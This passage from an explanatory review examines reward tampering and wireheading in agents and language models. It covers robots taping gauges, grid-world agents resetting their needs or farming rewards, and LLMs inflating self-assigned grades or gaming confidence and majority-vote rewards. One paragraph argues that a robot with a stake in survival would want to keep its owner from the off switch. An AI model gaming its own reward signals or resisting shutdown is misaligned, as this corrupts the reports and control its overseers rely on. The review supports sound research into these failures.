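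Hyland and Albarracin simulated a related choice. Their agent prefers one belief and can choose between evidence that supports it but requires a large change of mind, and evidence that contradicts it but requires only a small one. When the penalty for changing its mind is low, the agent picks the supporting evidence. Above a certain penalty, it switches to the contradicting evidence. In this set-up, reluctance to change its mind works against wishful thinking. But the agent compares the beliefs it would hold after seeing each piece of evidence, so it has to know what the evidence is before deciding whether to look. Alice's choice is harder to fault because she doesn't know how the university will reply.

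An agent that chooses its evidence forms a false belief more directly if it forgets that it chose. A robot that reads its gauge only right after charging will see "full" 77% of the time. If it treats these readings as typical, it will think its battery is usually full.

### Optimism and wishful thinking

Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, argue that this kind of bias is normal for any agent that active inference describes. The agent looks for observations that confirm its predictions, such as the taste of a coffee it expects to be drinking. Friston and others have concluded from this that all thinking is "wishful".

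Fisher and Hohwy distinguish wishful thinking in this sense from optimism. A wishful thinker acts to bring about what it expects, which may be dreadful. Optimism concerns whether outcomes are good or bad. An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, underestimates the chance of bad ones, and maintains this bias by learning more from good news than from bad. Fisher and Hohwy therefore object to how "optimism" was used in the dispute about dark rooms, where it meant little more than a firm expectation of one's preferred state. In that usage, an agent that expected to sit in the dark would also count as optimistic.

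On their account, optimism helps because it keeps an agent engaged with the world. People who overestimate how much diet and exercise will help them are more likely to eat well and exercise. The robot with the worn charger prefers taping (an expected free energy of 3.82) to charging (3.89) because charging fills the battery only 12% of the time. If it learns the charger's reliability from experience but counts each failure as half a failure, its estimate settles at 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.44), or 21%. This lowers the expected free energy of charging to 3.30, so the robot charges instead of taping. The false estimate helps here because charging was the useful action. If the robot could also send for a mechanic, optimism might make it wait too long to do so.

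Fisher and Hohwy describe a similar limit in people. One study found that optimists had a better immune response to stress than pessimists, but a worse one if the stress lasted more than a week. Fisher and Hohwy suggest that optimists keep struggling with a problem whether or not they can solve it.

They then make a much larger claim, that every existing agent is optimistic. Disorder tends to increase and eventually destroys any organism, so a realist should expect to die. An agent that keeps acting must believe, at the highest level of its model, that the world still offers it chances to survive. This may be true of anything that behaves as though it will survive, but such an agent need not learn more from good news than from bad, which is what the experiments on optimism measure. Qiao describes the evidence for that asymmetry as mixed, with some experiments finding none and others finding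 a stronger response to bad news.

An optimistic agent deceives itself if it skews its estimates toward pleasant ones because those improve its score. Natural selection can also build in an overestimate, because animals that try harder leave more offspring. Such an animal is badly calibrated, but it isn't deceiving itself, because it doesn't overestimate to improve its score.

Fisher and Hohwy think reality keeps wishful agents from losing touch with the truth. If there is no coffee in the house, no amount of expecting it will produce the taste. Consistent with this, participants in an experiment that Qiao cites updated optimistically when they expected no immediate answer but neutrally when the answer was about to come. But the world can correct an agent only through signals. Fisher and Hohwy set aside the case of an evil scientist who feeds a brain false input, yet an agent can create a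 small version of that case for itself with a taped gauge.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A machine can also become confident in a false belief without a faked sensor or a wish for the belief to be true. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this an *auto-suggestive delusion*. It affects models that learn to predict an expert's actions and then act on their own predictions.

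The smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then treats this choice as if the expert had made it and infers that the prize is certainly in box 1, although the correct probability is still one half.

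The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew its location, but the prize had no influence on the model's choice. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(a). An intervention is evidence about what it causes but not about what came before it, so after do(box 1) the probability of a prize in box 1 stays at one half. Applying this rule requires the model to represent correctly whether its choice affects the prize's location. If somebody put the prize into whichever box the model chose, the choice would determine where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues mention that the brain may do something similar. It sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory system, and one hypothesis is that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

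The error can survive contrary evidence, as Ortega and colleagues show in an example with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert in the recordings plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the imitating model plays a machine and wins nothing, the loss should divide the odds that this machine is the best, against any other, by three. But the model also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by six, so they double after a loss. In the paper's three sample runs of 20 plays, this model settled mainly on a wrong machine twice. When the model instead treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines and came to favour the best one in all three runs.

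*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from language models. A model that doesn't know who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell", and the guess becomes part of the text the model continues from. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so the model continues as if the guess were correct.

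Douglas and colleagues also tested a fix on a small model that had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts in the recordings knew them. The trained model predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last five, although those settings were guesses. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. Their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the model's success rate barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model still had to guess the last five settings, but it had largely stopped predicting success when it did. Marking the failures matters because, as Ortega and colleagues warn, retraining a model on its own text confirms the delusion if nothing in the data shows where the text was wrong.

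Despite the name, this is simply an error and doesn't depend on the model's goals. If the expert in the recordings had always opened the box with the frog, the model would predict a frog with the same confidence.

An agent's goal can distort its beliefs when it plans by assuming its own success. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that the naive way to turn choosing an action into inference is to condition on the desired outcome, as if it had already happened. Active inference tries to avoid doing this explicitly. Ortega and colleagues point out that this kind of conditioning gives the agent false information about hidden facts. Suppose a robot's charger is as likely to be broken as not, and charging fills the battery 80% of the time if the charger works but only the usual 10% if it is broken. A robot that assumes charging will end with a full battery infers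 that the charger works with a probability of 0.8/0.9, or 89%, without having looked at it. If it wanted an empty battery, the same reasoning would give 18%. This mistake in causal reasoning is a form of wishful thinking, because the robot's belief about the charger changes with its goal while the evidence stays the same.

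## Do bodily needs and the risk of death keep an agent honest?

When the battery robot has worked for reward so far, each new "full" reading has been worth as much as the last, whereas a hungry animal eventually has enough. The robot has also never been harmed by a flat battery, but an animal dies if it neglects its needs for long enough. Some researchers hope that machines would be safer if they had needs that can be satisfied, or bodies that can fail. Such needs would limit what an agent can gain by cheating, and an agent with such a body would risk harm if it cheated.

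### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the standard version of homeostatic reward. They describe the body by a list of variables h, such as glucose level and temperature, each with a set point. The drive D(h) is a single number for how far the variables are from their set points, for instance the sum of the squared gaps. The reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next:

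r = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

A meal is therefore very rewarding to a very hungry animal and only slightly rewarding to one that is nearly full. If the animal is already at its set point, the meal counts as a punishment because it pushes the body past that point.

Over several steps, the drives in the middle cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The rewards form a telescoping sum and the drive is never negative, so an agent can't collect more total reward than D₀, the drive it started with. This holds even if its needs keep growing back, because the growth counts as negative reward and later relief only makes up for it.

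The total ignores how the agent got there, which could be dangerous in a real body. Suppose the drive starts at 10. An agent can bring it straight to 0, or to 5 and then to 0, or let it double to 20 before bringing it to 0. All three routes earn 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the direct route earns 10, the gradual one 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, and the detour −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. In general, the discounted total is

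D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

so an agent gets the most reward by keeping its drive as low as possible, with extra weight on the near future. Keramati and Gutkin proved this for all routes that end at the set point. They suggest that it explains why animals discount future rewards at all.

Keramati and Gutkin also connect drive to surprisal. If evolution has made bodily states with higher drive less probable, with probability proportional to e^(−D(h)), then a state's drive equals its surprisal up to a constant, and the agent is rewarded for reducing surprisal. But unlike an active-inference agent, their agent has to compute a reward and learn from it.

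### What a limit on relief can achieve

Bounded needs appeal to people who work on AI safety because, past some point, more is no longer better. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposes safety benchmarks that include bounded goals. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests giving artificial agents internal variables such as available energy, heat and wear, each with a preferred range. The agent is penalized for leaving the range, and a weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the agent's task.

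The limit does not by itself stop tampering. The battery robot might have a drive of 1 when its gauge reads "not full" and 0 when it reads "full", with the reduction of this drive as its only reward. If it starts with a reading of "not full", always taping the gauge is worth 1 and always charging is worth 0.77. With the ordinary reward and a discount factor of 0.9, these policies were worth 10 and 7.7. The limit divides both values by ten, so the robot still prefers taping the gauge.

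Limiting the reward for relief helps when the agent also gets a reward for a task it can't fake. If the task's reward is larger than the most that relief can be worth, the agent has no reason to give up the task for relief. Without a limit, relief could be worth more than the task.

The limit also requires that rewarded actions actually reduce the need. Digestion is slow, so in Keramati and Gutkin's full model the animal estimates from taste how much good a food will do and is rewarded according to that estimate, while its body changes only by the true amount. They warn that their proof requires the estimate to be right on average, and mention saccharin, which tastes as if it contains calories but doesn't. Suppose an animal is 5 units short of energy, so that its drive is 25, and each sip of a sweet drink tastes like 1 unit but supplies none. Each sip therefore gives a reward of 25 − 16 =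 9. After three sips the animal has received a total reward of 27, more than its initial drive, but is as hungry as before.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) notes that animals may be born with such estimates or learn them by correcting errors. Learning would eventually end the unearned reward from the sweet drink, provided the animal can still sense that it is hungry.

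### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a case where the limit does hold and the task does give more reward. The agents moved around two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, they had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earned a reward of just under 1, which shrank slightly the longer the agent took.

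Each agent also had three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Every need started at 0.5 and grew a little at each step, up to a maximum of 1. A view the agent hadn't yet seen in that attempt reduced the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up an object or changing the state of a door reset the matching need to zero. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and no agent could collect more relief than that in one attempt.

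Metoyer also gave some of the agents a button that set all three needs to zero, using the grid worlds' seventh action, which normally does nothing. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, pressing it is tampering with the input to the reward function.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. PPO estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. Many programmers normalize these estimates, which means rescaling them within each small batch of experience. Metoyer trained agents with and without normalization. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of attempts near the end of training.

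| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalization | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the agents solved 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone, and with normalization on, they solved 11 of 20 DoorKey runs. Adding needs improved on that result when the agent couldn't reset them (20 of 20 at the slower growth rate) and worsened it when the agent could (1 of 20). With normalization off, agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey, so the same comparison isn't possible.

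When their needs grew slowly, the agents with the button pressed it on 6% of steps with normalization and 10% without it. When their needs grew fast, they pressed it on 27% and 19%. An agent choosing randomly among the seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. The agents' behaviour otherwise stayed close to random. The entropy of their choices was typically between 1.84 and 1.94, and the maximum for seven actions is ln 7, or 1.95. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only 14–17%, and they usually wandered until time ran out.

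### Why the reward isn't to blame

Tampering at every step is an agent's best strategy in Africa and Ting's dominance lemma, but not in Metoyer's worlds. There, an attempt that doesn't solve the task earns no task reward, so it is worth at most 0.75 however often the agent presses the button. A typical solution of DoorKey takes 17 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal is then worth about 0.83, and pressing the button once at the start adds nearly 0.75. An agent that does both would get about twice as much as one that only presses the button.

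Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by using a search program to find the shortest solution and replaying it with the needs switched on. Wherever Metoyer had trained agents with the button, the best solution tried earned at least 1.46. These solutions pressed the button once or twice, usually at the start and sometimes again just before the goal, to clear the needs that had built up on the way. The trained agents, replayed on the same DoorKey layouts, earned about 0.7. They collected 93–96% of the available relief and almost no other reward.

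The search used the whole grid, whereas the agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch in front of them. This leaves a gap in the proof, since the best policy for an agent with a limited view might be different. The gap probably doesn't matter much, because the agents without the button had the same limited view and solved most of their runs, and an agent with the button could have done the same by ignoring the button.

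So the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that would have earned more of the reward it was training on. Half of the 80 agents reached the goal within about the first 27,000 steps of training, and only one never reached it. But of the 77 that reached the goal and still failed in the end, only 7 had partly learned to get there before getting worse. The other 70 seem to have reached it by chance and learned nothing from it.

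Metoyer offers an untested explanation. An agent that acts almost at random presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it already gets most of the available relief. It can still learn from its needs, but mainly when to press. Pressing brings immediate and frequent relief, while the reward for the goal is rare. Normalization may shrink the rare reward further by comparing it with the frequent relief.

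The reward formula suggests another reason. An agent that opens the door ten steps into an attempt clears a need of about 0.56 and earns a reward of 0.32. If it pressed the button at the start, the need has grown to only 0.06 by then, and opening the door earns 0.004. The button therefore removes the small rewards that would have led the agent through the task. This fits other runs, in which Metoyer left only the need to explore and the agents did worse than agents with an ordinary bonus for new views. The needs had therefore helped mainly because the designer had made the key and the door into needs. But losing this help should leave an agent no worse off than one with the task reward alone. With normalization on, agents with only the task reward solved 11 runs, not 1, so the relief must also interfere in some other way.

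### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer then penalized the agents for each button press, in DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalization on. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they solved it in all 20, but they learned more slowly than agents that had no button, and 7 of the 20 agents still pressed the button at least once per attempt on average. With a penalty of 1, they solved the task in all 20 runs and stopped pressing the button.

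Metoyer had expected the penalty of 0.1 per press to fail, with only about 3 runs solved. A rough calculation shows why it worked. An agent that presses on 6% of steps in a long attempt makes the equivalent of about six presses, after discounting later ones. Those presses bring relief worth 0.69. At 0.01 per press, the penalties total 0.06, so pressing at random still brings a large net gain. At 0.1 they total 0.61, which removes nearly all of the gain.

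The best possible policy is much more sensitive than PPO to a penalty for pressing the button. In a simplified version of the grid, it gains only 0.012 from having the button when needs grow slowly, and it stops pressing if the penalty per press is more than about 0.011. A designer who based the penalty on an ideal agent might therefore choose 0.012 and expect the pressing to stop. Nobody has tested penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so it isn't known whether 0.012 would stop PPO from pressing.

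### Farming

Agents can also exploit homeostatic reward without tampering with their needs. Metoyer calls it "farming" when an agent repeats an event in the world that gives reward each time, such as dropping the key and picking it up again. The agent really picks up the key, so this is reward hacking but not tampering. Farming works only if needs grow back, since a need that stays at zero can't bring more relief.

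In DoorKey with normalization on and no button, farming became more common as needs grew faster. No agent farmed at growth rates of 1/640 or 1/160 per step, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30. While farming, an agent kept its need to grasp low, but its other two needs rose almost to their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farmers' total relief per attempt was between −1.5 and −1.3, so by their own measure they ended up worse off than when they started.

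With normalization off, no agent farmed its needs. But switching it off isn't a remedy, because agents with only the task reward then never learned DoorKey, and agents with the button failed as before. Metoyer also replaced the needs with a fixed reward for each event, with no limit on the total. All 20 agents farmed this reward, with about 297 pick-ups per attempt, even though normalization was off. The limit on relief therefore seems to remove one reason for farming, though it hasn't stopped PPO agents from farming when they gain nothing by it.

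### Nine predictions that failed

Before most of the experiments, Metoyer wrote down what should happen. The predictions form 23 hypotheses, of which 14 were supported and these nine were not:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| An index of "temptation", built from the growth rate, discount factor and size of the bonus, predicts how many agents farm | Cutting the index by nearly two-thirds left 7 of 10 agents farming, as before |
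| Agents don't farm if each event pays only once | The scoring rule counted all 10 as farmers, but they were dragging out their attempts, not repeating events |
| Farming takes hold before the agent has found the goal | Early starts in the goal room left 10 of 20 farming, against 9 of 20 without them |
| Bigger bonuses cause more farming, unless normalization cancels the difference | With normalization off, nobody farmed at any size of bonus |
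| Needs that grow back speed up learning | Agents whose needs didn't grow back solved the task slightly sooner |
| Normalization makes more agents press the button repeatedly | All 80 agents did so, with or without it |
| At a price of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail the task | All 20 solved it |
| Farming also occurs in KeyCorridor | Agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but none was still classed as a farmer at the end |
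| At least a fifth of the agents that found the goal and lost it had partly learned it | 7 of 77 had |

Most of these failures concern why and when agents cheat, and don't affect the main comparison. They are a good reason to be cautious about Metoyer's explanation, which came after several earlier ones had failed.

The main result is too large to be chance, but it comes from one author, two small tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer never changed the small bonus that PPO gives agents for varying their choices. Since the failed agents acted almost at random, a smaller bonus might have changed the outcome. The button was also always within reach, and pressing it usually carried no penalty, conditions more generous than most real systems would offer. Metoyer recorded digital fingerprints of the prediction files for the last three rounds, which prove that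 the files have not changed since. No outside service recorded the time, so readers have only Metoyer's word that the predictions came before the training.

### Can the risk of death do better?

Metoyer's agents lost reward when they neglected their needs, but suffered no other harm. Each attempt ended after a fixed time, and the next began with fresh needs. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) would not say these agents had bodies. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, they argue that useful caution and concern for others come from two conditions that living things share. The first is that the agent's sensors, actuators and decision-making are parts of the world and can be damaged. The second is that the agent drifts towards states from which it can never act again, unless it works to prevent this.

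Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that these conditions favour safe behaviour. An agent that has to keep itself going over a long time does best to keep many options open. They measure these options by empowerment, the influence an agent's actions have on what happens later, which a dead agent lacks. To protect its options, the agent needs a good causal model of the world and of itself, and it should be wary of anything it can't undo. Other agents can also widen or narrow its options, so it often benefits from keeping them well and able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent that comes to depend on others in this way to start treating their welfare as part of its own.

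Simulations support some of this. Simulated agents that tried to keep as many future paths open as possible went straight to food when their energy was low and otherwise behaved in varied, exploratory ways. In another experiment, embodiment alone didn't produce care for others. Agents that could see a partner's needs helped only when the researchers made those needs part of the agents' own drive.

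An agent with a built-in drive to help others can also satisfy that drive by changing only what it perceives. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines homeostatic reward as the "internally perceived" reduction of deviations from the set points. If a care robot's drive depends on the distress it perceives in a patient, the robot can lower that drive by comforting the patient or by looking away.

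The argument has a similar difficulty with the agent's own body. Christov-Moore and colleagues want the agent's model to include the condition of its sensors, so that the agent knows when they are unreliable. This would prevent honest mistakes, such as when the robot, whose model didn't include tape, concluded that taping its gauge had filled its battery. But a robot that understands its gauge also knows how tape would affect the reading, so whether it uses the tape depends on what it stands to lose.

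### The robot that can stop for good

Suppose that in every period in which the robot doesn't charge, it runs a risk d of stopping for good after it has received that period's reward. Charging carries no such risk. The robot again gets 1 for each "full" reading, so with a discount factor of 0.9, always charging is still worth 7.7. If it tapes the gauge afresh in every period and never charges, it gets 1 for as long as it lasts, which is worth

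1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − d))

This is more than 7.7 only if d is below about 3.3%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to 0.3%. Patience made an agent more willing to fetch the tape in the earlier calculations, but here it makes the robot more careful because it has a longer future to lose. On this comparison, Christov-Moore and colleagues seem to be right, since even a small risk of death is enough to make the robot do its job.

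The comparison assumes, however, that the robot must choose between taping and charging in every period. If the tape stays on, the robot can tape once, accept the risk for a single period and then charge for the rest of its life under a gauge that always reads "full". That is worth

1 + 0.9(1 − d) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 − 9d

| Risk d in a period without charging | Always charge | Always tape | Tape once, then always charge |
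|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3.3% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 2.7 | 7.3 |

Taping the gauge once is better than always charging unless d is above about 26%, and the threshold is still 23% with a discount factor of 0.99. The risk of death therefore gives the agent a strong reason to keep charging but very little reason to leave the gauge alone. Metoyer's ideal agent behaves similarly, pressing the button once or twice and then doing the task.

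The owner may not mind at first, because the battery is usually full. But if the charger breaks, a robot with a working gauge would notice within a few periods and could call for a mechanic, while the robot with the taped gauge keeps trying to charge from the dead charger until it runs out of power.

A robot that foresees this has a reason to leave the gauge alone. Suppose a taped gauge adds a risk of stopping in every later period, because the robot can't see that something has gone wrong, and this risk is as high as in the period when it applies the tape. The calculation is then the same as for always taping, and the robot leaves the gauge untaped if the risk is above 3.3%. The risk of death can therefore deter a robot from tampering with a sensor, but only if it needs that sensor to stay alive.

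Even this protection fails if the robot can overwrite just its reward, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner did. A mortal robot with that option would set its reward to 1 but keep its gauge accurate. It could then still charge whenever it had to, so the risk of stopping would not deter it.

The robot also has to know about the risk, and it can hardly learn this by trial and error. Keramati and Gutkin think animals avoid fatal states without ever visiting them, because the drive rises well before the danger point. In one of their simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit at a time in either direction. Over a million trials it never went beyond 40 units, because each step away from the set point brought a punishment that made the next one less likely. But this punishment depends on the drive, so an agent that has reset its needs no longer receives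 it and, if it learns only from reward, has no other reason to turn back.

Giving an agent something to lose may also make it resist being switched off, as Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. Nobody has built such agents yet, so this remains a hope. Being switched off by its owner is exactly as bad for the robot as running out of charge, so whatever makes it recharge also gives it a reason to keep its owner away from the switch.

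## Do language models game signals that they produce themselves?

Metoyer's agents could reset their needs only because the experimenter had given them a button. A language model that grades its own work needs no button, because it writes the grade itself. Developers often ask models to judge their own output. Africa and Ting mention Constitutional AI, which trains a model on its criticisms of its own answers, and self-refinement, in which a model revises a draft using its own assessment. They tested what happens when the model's grade is also its reward.

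### A model that marks its own summaries

Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit sums, and summarised news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" meant a ROUGE score, which measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The runs differed in where the reward came from:

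| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The outside score |
| Honest | Yes | The outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When the Llama model graded its own summaries for reward (the Selfgrade condition), its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting also report grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade, but still about 0.55 in Honest, where the grade did not affect the reward.

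Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts and the same two steps, an answer followed by a grade, so the difference of 0.37 between them comes from what sets the reward, not from asking for a grade. The 0.55 needs another explanation. Despite its name, the Honest condition doesn't reward honest grades, because its reward depends only on the summary. ROUGE also scores a good summary well below 1 if its wording differs from the reference, so a model that gave that summary 0.7 would seem to be inflating heavily. Some of what Africa and Ting call overconfidence may just be a mismatch between the model's scale and ROUGE's.

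The comparison also changes two things at once, because Selfgrade starts rewarding the grade and stops rewarding the quality of the summary. If accuracy in Honest was about 0.20, as in Control, then the average grade in Honest was about 0.75, and Selfgrade raised it by roughly 0.2. The other 0.15 or so of the difference comes from lower accuracy. One would expect accuracy to fall when nothing rewards good summaries, even if the model never learned to inflate its grades. A run with random rewards would help separate the two effects.

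Inflation was smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task makes the certain reward from a top grade more attractive early in training, because honest work looks less promising. But inflation can't be more than 1 minus the accuracy. A model that gets 80% of reviews right and always gives itself full marks inflates by only 0.20, so a low figure doesn't show that it is less inclined to cheat.

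Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as "additive reward sources". In Selfgrade, however, a correct answer brought no reward by itself. A simpler explanation seems to be that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and training did not discourage correct answers.

By the dominance lemma, the best policy here is for the model to give its own summaries full marks. Training can find that policy easily, because a model that overrates its summaries from the start often gives them high grades. Africa and Ting don't say how many times they repeated each run, so it is hard to judge how much the results would vary.

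### Confidence as a reward

Africa and Ting designed their experiment to make cheating easy. Other researchers use a model's own internal signals as its reward, hoping to improve its reasoning. Models usually learn to reason from problems with known answers, but those answers are expensive to collect and don't exist for unsolved problems. A model's confidence is very easy to measure, and confident answers are more often right.

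Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty is the average distance between these probabilities and a uniform distribution U, which makes all tokens equally likely:

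self-certainty = (1/n) Σ KL[ U || pᵢ ]

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ is the set of probabilities before token i. For example, in a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The model writes seven answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. This procedure doesn't use the correct answer.

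The early results were good. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, improved from 67% to 79% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 83% after training on true answers. It also improved from 9% to 15% on a programming test, although it had practised only maths. Training on true maths answers didn't improve its programming.

A smaller model's score on the school problems rose from 0.2% to 71%, but the model is very unlikely to have learned that much maths from its own confidence. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so the low score understated its maths ability. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also attribute most of the early gains to better instruction-following and only a little to better reasoning. Models that developers had already trained to follow instructions gained little.

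Zhang and colleagues used self-certainty and two related rewards based on entropy. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, eventually below its starting level, but Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in maths, kept improving. Zhao and colleagues may have seen a slight decline of the same kind, as their 3-billion-parameter model scored 81% on the school problems after ten updates but 79% at the end.

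All three rewards make the model's choice of words less varied. Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer during training, and they think this explains the decline. Models are often uncertain at points where such a word might come, because the argument could continue or change direction. Training that penalises uncertainty would then also discourage a model from questioning what it has just written.

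The exact form of the reward affects how a model fails. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five internal rewards on one small model. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made the answers very short. This probability is a product over all the tokens, so if each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. Rewarding low average entropy made the model pad its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict. This resembles an agent hiding in a dark room, where its input is predictable, except that the model produces the predictable text itself.

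One of these entropy rewards is the negative of the average surprisal of the model's own words. Surprisal limits what an active-inference agent can gain by changing its beliefs, but only when its sensory reading and its model are fixed. Here neither is fixed, because the language model writes the text being scored, and training changes the model that scores it.

Freezing the scorer doesn't stop a model from gaming its score. Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. Around the hundredth update, the model in training began to append a second, already solved problem to each answer. This probably raised its score because self-certainty is averaged over tokens and the text of a solved problem is easy to predict. The answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation when they updated the scorer along with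 the model, and they conclude that updating prevents it. But Zhang and colleagues and He and colleagues also updated their scorers and still saw accuracy fall, so updating may only delay the failure or change its form.

### Agreement as a reward

A model can also be its own answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model with 7 billion parameters write 32 answers to each maths question, and they treated the most common final answer as correct:

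r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

On two of three training sets, rewarding the model for agreement among its own answers matched the best accuracy it reached with true answers, and roughly doubled its original accuracy on new competition problems. On the third, harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while the reward suddenly rose. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the full reward because all 32 of its answers to a question agreed.

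Whether this counts as wireheading depends on the purpose of the vote. If the vote is meant to measure correctness, the model has learned to fake the measurement. If the designers chose to reward agreement itself, the model's answers really do agree, and the case is more like the boat that circled the lagoon hitting targets.

He and colleagues show how the vote reinforces whichever answer is already most common. Each update moves the model towards a policy in which the odds of that answer are e^(1/β) times what they were, where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose 45% of a model's answers to a question give the same wrong result, 35% are right and the rest are scattered. With β = 1, three full steps would raise the share of the wrong answer to 69%, 86% and then 94%, while the share of the right answer would fall to 4%. Real updates go only part of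 the way each time, but in the same direction. If the right answer had been the most common at the start, the same process would have strengthened it instead.

On this account, internal rewards mostly amplify what a model already prefers. He and colleagues tested this by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. Its main answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. They also tuned the settings for all five rewards, but even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates. They suspect that the problem is fundamental and not a matter of engineering.

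Their theorem assumes that the most common answer to each question never changes. The model would then settle on one answer per question, and these answers could differ between questions. Shafayat and colleagues saw a worse result, in which the model gave the same answer to nearly all questions. Explaining this result requires looking at how training on one question affects the others.

A model is normally trained on a batch of many questions at once, and all of them change the same parameters. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong vote therefore does little harm, but many wrong votes do harm when they push the parameters in the same direction. Making a large batch four times larger quadruples the signal its questions share but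 only about doubles the unrelated error.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the ground-truth labels. When they flipped up to 30% at random, the average direction of the update stayed the same. That direction was destroyed when they flipped the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the errors of majority voting behaved like random flips, and the expected update pointed the same way as with true answers.

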